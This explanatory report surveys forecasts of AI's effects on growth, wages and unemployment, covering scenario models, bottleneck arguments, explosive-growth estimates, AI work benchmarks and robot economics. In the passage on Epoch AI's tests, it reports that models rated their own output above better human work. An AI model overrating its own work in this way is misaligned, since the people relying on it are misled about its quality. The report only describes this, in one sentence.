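*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030, but attaches no probabilities to them. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

In their model, output comes from a very large number of tasks, each done by people or by capital, which includes AI. The tasks complement each other, so when AI makes some cheaper, buyers spend a larger share of their money on the rest. AI affects only cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, which about 62% of workers hold. Workers who lose one of these jobs have to spend time searching for another, often in a different occupation. Investors supply more capital when its return rises. A bigger economy spends more on research, which adds slightly to growth.

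The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how disruptive it is for workers. The first six rows below are assumptions for 2030 and the rest are results:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | | 35% | 57% | 120% |
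| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of switching occupation (normal = 0.17) | | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
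| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The results differ much more than the assumptions because the effects multiply. The gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of tasks AI can affect, times the share of that work done with AI, times the gain on each task, times labour's 60% share of income. In the substantial scenario that is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3%. (The gain enters as a logarithm, so 0.45 corresponds to the 57% in the table.) Each of the first three numbers is between 2.5 and 3 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but their product is 20 times larger. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because higher returns attract investment, which makes the capital stock in the extreme scenario 56% larger than it would be without AI.

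The labour share depends on how firms use AI. If AI replaces a worker on a task, all the pay for that task goes to capital, even if the switch saves the firm very little. The pay stays with the worker if AI only helps them do the task. After firms automate some tasks, buyers spend relatively more on the tasks people still do, which returns some income to labour, but scarce capital becomes more expensive, which takes some away. New tasks for people also raise the labour share, but the extreme scenario has none.

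The extreme scenario is unusual because the country becomes much richer while workers as a whole gain almost nothing. GDP is a third larger than it would be without AI and the labour share is a quarter smaller, so total labour income hardly changes (1.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.60). Capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less, while other workers earn 34% more because AI has made manual and personal work relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring what cognitive workers lost would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the main US pension and health programmes for older people. They need GDP, the labour share and wages both to describe the problem and to calculate the size of the remedy.

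The results for pay are much less secure than those for output, because whether wages rise or fall depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 9% below its path without AI, instead of 10% above it. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, the wage would be 30% above that path. GDP would be 21% to 43% higher than without AI across the three cases. Past saving rates imply a smaller response of capital than Korinek and colleagues assume, but they defend their figure on the ground that world markets finance data centres and builders finish them within a year or two.

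Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly cognitive wages adjust. If they fell at once to whatever level employers would pay, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42% less than without AI, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, while those still working would earn 3% more than without AI.

Less powerful AI could be worse for workers than its effect on GDP suggests. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues keep the capabilities, adoption and gains of the substantial scenario, but assume that AI mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and attracts little new capital. In that variant, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but labour income is lower, and compensating cognitive workers in full would use 84% of the extra GDP.

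The model's omissions push its results in different directions. It leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030, as well as recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. It also leaves out the possibility that research speeds up automation, the feedback that produces growth explosions in Trammell and Korinek's review. As a result, even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, lists objections from outside economists. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible.

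These strands of work also have people in common and ties to Anthropic, which sells the technology being studied. Anton Korinek works there and co-wrote both the scenarios and the review. Restrepo sits on the company's Economic Advisory Council and commented on a draft of the scenarios. The scenarios are not flattering to Anthropic, since the fastest growth comes with the worst unemployment, but economists with no connection to an AI company might choose different assumptions.

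The scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so the record-low US labour share and the 2.4% productivity growth of late 2026 are compatible with any of them. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities improve, how fast firms adopt it and how much productivity they gain. By 2030, annual GDP growth differs by 13 percentage points between the modest and extreme scenarios, a gap that ordinary national accounts could easily detect.

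## The view that bottlenecks will keep growth moderate

Other economists expect AI to become extremely capable but still expect growth at rates that earlier generations have seen. Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they take 4 to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and call rates above 10% extremely unlikely. They accept that growth could explode in theory, but doubt that it will happen soon, because whatever AI cannot yet do will hold back the rest of the economy.

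### What a cheaper task is worth

Suppose a task makes up 5% of an economy's costs, and a new technology makes it 30% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 1.5% less (0.05 × 0.30), or about 1.5% more output with the same resources. This rule is called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. Even if the task became free, output would rise by only about 5%, so a technology can transform an occupation without raising GDP much.

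When firms sell to each other, the right weight for a producer's productivity gain is its sales divided by GDP, because its customers benefit too. In the economy of planks and tables, the furniture maker adds 60% of the value, but its sales equal the whole of GDP. If it learns to make 10% more tables from the same planks and labour, real GDP rises by 10%, not 6%. The rule is exact only for small changes in competitive markets, and it leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity attracts.

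The rule does not by itself imply slow growth. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that apply the same formula and get very different results. Daron Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI on tasks worth a little under 5% of the economy, at an average saving of about 14%. Total factor productivity would then rise by roughly 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel judged that AI would affect more work and save more on it, and their middle estimate is a gain of about 0.7% a year.

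Either gain raises the level of output, but growth returns to its old rate once firms have finished adopting the technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention with this temporary effect on growth. They contrast it with the dynamo, which kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

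### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the music was written. Musicians' pay still has to rise to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity is growing, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which sectors that improve quickly shrink as a share of spending until slower ones dominate it.

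Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and making a table or giving a day of nursing care takes one worker one day. Households want tables and care in equal amounts, so the economy produces 50 of each a day. If new machinery makes table-making ten times faster, workers move into nursing until the economy produces about 91 of each, an increase of 82%. Tables now account for 9% of spending instead of half. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9% to output, and tables fall to 1% of spending. No improvement in table-making can lift output above 100 of each, because 100 workers can give at most 100 days of care a day. The cost-share rule holds throughout, but tables' share of spending keeps shrinking.

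Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. For most of the twentieth century, growth and capital's share of income stayed steady as automation continued. The Baumol effect helps explain why, since each wave of automation added machines but also reduced the share of spending on what those machines produced.

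Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, builds on this history in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She cites William Nordhaus's figures showing that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. Both are indispensable but no longer drive growth. Coyle concludes that growth comes from unsolved problems whose solutions people value, so the important question about AI is what people will want it for. Most studies estimate only how much it will raise productivity.

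However, a small share of GDP is an imperfect measure of a technology's contribution. Electricity raised output mostly in the factories and homes that used it, not in power stations. Coyle's examples also come from times when displaced workers could move on to problems that machines could not solve, which would be impossible under full automation. She responds that value would shift towards trust, human relationships and things made by hand. Pal lists much the same things but expects GDP to become meaningless, while Coyle expects it to consist of different activities.

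### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, apply the same reasoning to the tasks within production. They compare these tasks to the links of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones gives his own research as an example. His phone has about a hundred million times as many transistors as a 1970s computer, but he is nowhere near a hundred million times more productive, because he still has to decide which questions to ask and which data to use.

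How much a weak link matters depends on how easily firms can use more of one task in place of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, tasks must come in fixed proportions, like the tables and care above. At 0.5, if one task's price halves relative to another's, firms use about 40% more of it relative to the other. The table shows what happens if AI does some tasks for free and workers move to the rest:

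| Share of costs that AI removes | Output, elasticity 0 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

At an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more, output would have no limit even if AI did only 5% of the work. Below 1, output has a limit, but a high one when AI does nearly everything. If AI took over half of all work, by cost, in 15 years, output would grow by an extra 4.7% a year with an elasticity of 0 and 9.7% with 0.5. People who agree about what AI will be able to do could therefore predict either moderate or double-digit growth because of a modest disagreement about substitution.

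In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti estimate these forces from the history of US industries. They find that the gains from automation have come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In their projection, AI automates research as well as production and growth accelerates, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 and about 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute scenarios, in which output could be 32% higher as early as 2030. Those scenarios describe what would follow if AI spread much faster than past technologies did, whereas the projection with Tonetti is based on the historical record.

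### Coordination as the missing ability

Another weak link may be the ability of AI systems to work together. Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg. They try to explain why the economy looks almost unchanged even though AI agents have improved exponentially. Imas says this is partly because economists and engineers have studied single agents, whereas most production takes place in competing organisations.

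The essay distinguishes competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, or the ability of agents to cooperate. Better competence changes wages and prices and shifts work between people and machines, but leaves the structure of industries much as it was. Difficulty with coordination limits how large a firm can grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying it on the market. People are expensive to organise because they need managers and meetings and misunderstand one another. If agents could coordinate cheaply, firms might grow far beyond their present size. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports the essay's argument that crossing the coordination threshold could bring abrupt changes in employment, wages and market concentration.

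The essay gives a reason why AI's effects have been small so far and might grow quite suddenly, so it does not predict that growth will stay moderate. Imas and his colleagues expect wages to change before employment or market structure, and they want researchers to track coordination, which most tests of AI ignore. If they are right, the 4 to 5% baseline depends partly on how long AI agents remain poor at coordinating.

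### Moll and Imas's case

Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, since growth rates that sound modest compound into enormous changes:

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | Who has suggested such a rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | Roughly the recent US pace |
| 4.7% | 2 times | Moll and Imas's baseline is 4 to 5% |
| 10 to 15% | 4 to 8 times | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
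| 30% | 51 times | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness* |
| 100% | 33,000 times | Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, in a post that Musk endorsed |

Growth would also take time to speed up, so it would later have to be even faster to reach any of these levels. The exercise is a good check on whether forecasters mean what they say, but it gives no reason why an economy could not grow eightfold, and several of the forecasts are for a burst lasting a few years.

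Moll and Imas next show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from modest-looking numbers. Suppose machines do all the work, every $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, and 8% of machines wear out each year. If owners reinvest 40% of output, the stock of machines grows by 12% a year (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.08), and output grows at the same rate. If owners reinvest 20%, growth is only 2%. Moll and Imas argue that such models contain hidden assumptions, all of which must hold for double-digit growth.

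AI would have to automate work quickly and across the whole economy. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds that although adoption is growing rapidly, most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. The Baumol effect, jobs too messy to automate, services that people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs all work against this. Somebody would have to buy all the output, and firms would have to expect those buyers before they invested. This matters because, in the example above, halving the reinvestment rate cuts growth from 12% to 2%. It would also have to be the case that AI-driven cyberattacks did not destroy much of the gain.

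Finally, AI would have to automate research and so make technology itself advance explosively. EconoTimes reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all the research work that involves no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics. It could rise only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratories and experiments would still limit progress. Even a fourfold rise in biology would be extraordinary, but a one-time rise would not produce a self-sustaining explosion.

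Requiring all five assumptions to hold makes the case for moderate growth look stronger than it is. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 17%. But they are not independent, because AI that could handle messy jobs would probably also speed up research, and would give firms more reason to invest. Not all five are necessary either, since the machine economy above grows by 12% a year without any new technology.

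Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Some insiders, they add, may also have motives for optimism or find the mathematics of growth models seductive. These explanations may be true of some forecasters, but that would not show that their forecasts are wrong.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against explosive growth, and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 on it. The second group wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. At these 4 to 1 odds, the bet favours the fast-growth side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Although they disagree about explosive growth,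 both sides accept GDP as the measure. They agreed to use BEA's official series, to count only humans in the population even if statisticians one day include AI systems, and to adjust the payments for consumer prices.

### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) wrote in their review of the debate, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, that critics often say physical limits or scarce inputs will slow growth without calculating by how much. Jones and Tonetti have since answered that objection with a calibrated model. But their result depends on the assumptions that tasks will remain as hard to substitute for one another as they have been, and that only people will be able to do some of them.

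Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE that gave a very different result. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, although reaching 30% a year takes automation of roughly 50 to 70%. In the weak-links table, automating 30% of work makes output 1.4 to 2 times larger, which is equivalent to two to four years of 20% growth. GATE's result is therefore possible if the gain arrives that quickly, but sustaining that rate takes further automation or the rapid building of more machines.

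The fastest growth estimates come from studying how quickly machines could reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an automated economy could copy its own factories, mines and power plants. With full automation and no other technical progress, the economy could double in about a year. This is a maximum rate, which requires the economy to concentrate on the industries that matter most for copying itself and to delay improvements in things people want for themselves, such as homes and holidays.

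The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the long-run predictions of such models are very sensitive to one assumption. If AI replaces all labour, output depends only on capital. Growth can then continue for ever if doubling capital at least doubles output, but it eventually fades if doubling capital yields slightly less. This objection weakens the claim that growth would accelerate towards infinity more than it weakens forecasts for the next few decades, because growth can stay very fast for a long time when returns fall only slightly.

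In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell points out that overlooking a bottleneck can make a growth forecast too high, if the bottleneck slows growth, or too low, if AI can relieve it. For example, adding researchers brings diminishing returns partly because human brains exchange ideas slowly. A larger artificial mind might not have that problem.

He also questions the practice of dividing jobs into tasks. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI gave him the example of writing him an email and then discussing it on a call. AI could write the email, but she would have to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Automating the email alone would have saved her no time, but automating the call as well would have saved all of it. If many jobs are like this, the economic effects of AI will arrive later and more suddenly than task-based models predict. Slow growth today would then be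 poor evidence about growth in ten years.

In another reply to the Baumol effect, Coey (2025) argues that growth can stagnate precisely because the improving sectors' output has become so abundant that its price has collapsed. Such an economy might be utterly changed and still record low growth. Coey accepts much of what Moll and Imas say about GDP but disputes what it means for people's lives. Moll and Imas agree that GDP may miss some of the benefits.

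The disagreement is also partly about scope. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI chapter of the US president's annual economic report, mostly covers narrow or specialised AI. It says that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but leaves that case for further study. Forecasts made on this basis are not evidence that general AI would have moderate effects.

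### Musk's forecast and the official figures

Musk forecast that double-digit US growth would arrive between late December 2026 and late June 2027. Shortly before he posted the forecast, official figures had shown growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Stocktwits' *World’s Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*. BEA reported the same rate for the third quarter of 2026.

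US growth fell from 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second. These four quarters average about 2.2%, below the 3.1% average since 1947 that Econbrowser gives.

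Hours worked are barely rising, so double-digit growth would have to come almost entirely from output per hour. Productivity in nonfarm business has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, barely more than its average since 1947. The strongest sign of a faster pace in the BLS release is that productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew by 5.0% over the past year.

Musk's deadline has not passed, but he has lowered his expectations. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026), he guesses that AI will roughly double US growth to about 4% in 2027, "Maybe even more". Twelve days later he guessed that growth would be above 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Growth of 4% would be good by recent standards but less than half of what he predicted in 2025.

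Even the 4.3% quarter is weak evidence of what AI can produce, because Brown attributes the upward revision to spending by consumers and on AI infrastructure and software. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, uses the Federal Reserve's main model to estimate the effect of the boom on GDP. He finds that data-centre construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of rising share prices on spending brings the total to 0.6%, and these gains could reverse if the boom ended. He also sees signs that AI is raising productivity, but calls them small and debatable. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

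### Nordhaus's tests

An acceleration that is still too small to show in GDP might appear first in other figures. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, worked out what to look for in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). By a singularity he means a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. He argues that this depends on whether information can substitute for other inputs. If it can, cheaper computing will take a growing share of spending and the economy will speed up. If it cannot, the Baumol effect will shrink it. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near. Five of the signs he considered read as follows on recent US data:

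| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.4% over the past year, against 2.2% a year since 1947 | Barely |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Labour share at 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Hourly pay up 0.7% over the past year, after inflation | No |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a faster rate | Prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs are rising | No |
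| Computing becomes a larger part of the capital stock | Investment in data centres has climbed sharply | Probably |

The two clearest positive signs have other explanations. The US labour share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. Investment in data centres reflects what investors expect from AI, which may differ from what it delivers. The negative signs are not conclusive either. In several of the models in Trammell and Korinek's review, growth explodes while wages stagnate, and chip prices can rise because demand exceeds manufacturing capacity. A sustained rise in productivity growth would be the most informative sign.

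Three groups disagree about timing: Pal and Musk, the economists who model full automation, and the economists who expect bottlenecks. Pal assumes that machines will soon do every essential task. Restrepo, Trammell and Korinek work out what would follow if they did, and Moll and Imas doubt that they will within 15 years. The economists also disagree about how easily cheap machine work can replace whatever stays scarce, and about whether the owners of machines would reinvest enough to keep growth accelerating. Neither group of economists expects to give up GDP, wages or the labour share as concepts, whereas Pal thinks GDP is finished.

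## Whether AI and robots can make goods and services abundant

Pal and Musk expect abundance because they think machines will soon do almost all work. Abundance would require AI to do knowledge work to a standard that customers accept, robots to do physical work cheaply, and the resulting machine economy to grow fast enough to supply everyone. AI improved enormously at knowledge work in 2026, but the case for robots and rapid physical growth still depends much more on calculation than on what robots have done.

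### Knowledge work

Most AI benchmarks test one skill at a time, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

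The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the improvement came from better set-ups. By July the Center was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

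These scores don't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need physical labour or contact with other people, or whose results take time to appear. The Center found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. But the models it tested in July still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

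AI work is also some way from being free. Suppose a client tries AI first on every project, spends $150 on each attempt (the limit that the Center set for Fable 5), and hires a professional whenever AI fails. If AI succeeds 41.3% of the time regardless of a project's price, the average cost falls from $633 to about $522 ($150 + 0.587 × $633), a saving of 18%. But the median project would cost $267 instead of $200, so hiring a professional from the start would be cheaper. The saving should grow, because AI costs less than the limit on many projects and its prices are falling. But even free AI would cut the bill by only 41%, because professionals would still have to do the projects that AI failed.

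A freelance project with a clear brief is easier to hand over to AI than most of what an employee does, so Epoch AI tests models on its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its staff. Its October 2026 round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

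Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 had scored 82%, but that none of the six models in that round had met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. An employer who gets work that is 82% right still needs someone to find and fix the other 18%, so the savings may stay small until scores approach 100%, and then grow quickly.

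OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish its own researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, the September *Research acceleration* (2026).

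The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. AI's price per unit of work is falling fast, but people at the frontier are responding by buying far more of it.

If progress continues at anything like this pace, software, designs and legal drafts could become very cheap within a few years. That would not make most of what households buy abundant, because things such as houses also take physical work, materials and land. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, makes a similar distinction in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), where he calls the model "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

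### Robots and physical work

Factories around the world use more than four million industrial robots, but most are arms that repeat programmed movements in one place. Abundance would need machines that can switch between jobs as people do, and few of these exist. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to work out what such robots could do for growth. He describes their production as near zero today, but reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can run robot arms and fly drones.

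Binder argues that robots are held back by a lack of intelligence rather than by their bodies. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement at great cost. Human-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later ones have built underwater structures and performed surgery. Binder reasons that any AI that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate such machines.

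The history supports part of this argument by showing that machines can do skilled physical work when they are controlled well. But a remotely operated machine still needs an operator, so it saves no labour. Firms used such machines where people could not safely go, and had little reason to test whether the machines could match a cleaner or a plumber on speed and cost. Current AI is also weak at real-time control. The Center for AI Safety found that operating graphical software was among agents' worst skills, and that they could not playtest a live game. Robots' abilities may therefore lag well behind AI's scores on knowledge work. Still, anyone who expects AI to master all remote work has good reason to expect capable robots soon afterwards.

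The case also depends on price. Binder notes that a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree costs about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that gives the technical version of his argument, he estimates that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. He expects mass production to bring the cost down to tens of thousands, since the parts resemble those of a car.

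A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker round the clock would save $5,040 a week and repay its price in six weeks. Binder gives no figures for how fast or reliably today's robots work, and the result is very sensitive to both:

| Price of robot | Speed compared with a person | Hours a week | Human supervision | Time to repay the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Same | 168 | None | 6 weeks |
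| $30,000 | Same | 40 | None | 25 weeks |
| $30,000 | Half | 40 | None | 50 weeks |
| $30,000 | Half | 40 | A quarter of the time | 2 years |
| $200,000 | Half | 40 | A quarter of the time | 13 years |

These figures leave out electricity, repairs and interest. A half-speed robot that needed a person's attention half the time would never repay its price. Records of how many hours robots work unaided for paying customers would therefore be much better evidence than demonstration videos or target prices.

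If demand surged, manufacturers could probably scale up production of humanoid robots quickly. Binder cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that they could be making 5 to 15 million a year by 2030. Epoch AI based the estimate on component supply chains, and found that production of established types of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months.

### How fast machines could multiply

Binder's growth calculation assumes that AI and robots can do all work at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. Under these assumptions, machines can build more machines without people to staff them, so the only limit on growth is how quickly the economy's physical capital can reproduce itself.

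To find that speed, he uses the US input-output table, which shows, for example, how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of cars. BEA builds the table from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every five years, and the most recent one covers about 400 industries in 2017. Other data give the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

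A much smaller economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose it has only power stations and steel mills, and no consumers:

- Making a tonne of steel uses one unit of electricity.
- A power station that generates one unit a year contains 0.5 tonnes of steel.
- A mill that makes one tonne a year contains 0.2 tonnes of steel.

A power station takes half a year to generate the 0.5 units of electricity needed to make its steel. Binder calls this the payback time, or how long a sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The mill's payback time is 0.2 years.

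If mills took no steel to build, the economy could grow at a rate of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 a year and would double every four months. But making more steel requires more mills as well as more electricity. Each extra tonne a year takes 0.5 tonnes of steel for the electricity supply and 0.2 tonnes for the mills, or 0.7 tonnes in total, so the economy grows at 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 a year and doubles every six months. Any one sector's payback time therefore sets an upper limit on growth, and the economy always grows more slowly than that limit because every sector has to expand together.

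In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates payback times for the real US economy, assuming that robots and computers do the work and factories run round the clock. He does this for present technology and for an economy that runs on electricity from solar panels:

| Sector | Payback time, present technology | Payback time, solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
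| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Compute | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Fastest doubling time of the whole economy* | *7 months* | *17 months* |

Energy production is the tightest constraint in both cases, by a wide margin with solar power. But even if energy were free and technology otherwise unchanged, the fastest doubling time would fall only from about 7 months to 5.5, because the economy would still need machine tools and steel. This counts against the idea that energy will be the last thing to remain scarce.

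Solar power could also come to limit growth much less. Binder sketches panels designed to last one year instead of 25. They would generate as much energy as was used to make them in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines included, compared with about a year for present panels. Counting the factories that make the equipment, such a system could double in size in two or three weeks. Some of the technology is not yet produced at scale. Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might then limit growth more than energy does.

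The headline estimate, a doubling in about a year, comes from the first part of the series, which uses present production methods and adds obstacles one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, factories run as now | Doubling time, factories run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
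| + time to deliver equipment and put up buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + people consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

An economy that doubles every three years grows by 26% a year, so even the slowest of these cases involves far faster growth than the US has ever had. The main reason for this faster growth is reinvestment. The US now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them.

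An economy can grow this fast without making goods and services abundant for people. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from 1% now, and construction nearly 20%, up from 5%. It would produce few of the things people want for themselves. If its owners reinvested only half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods and services to people. Binder expects them to reinvest more than that, because countries and companies that consumed more would soon fall behind their rivals.

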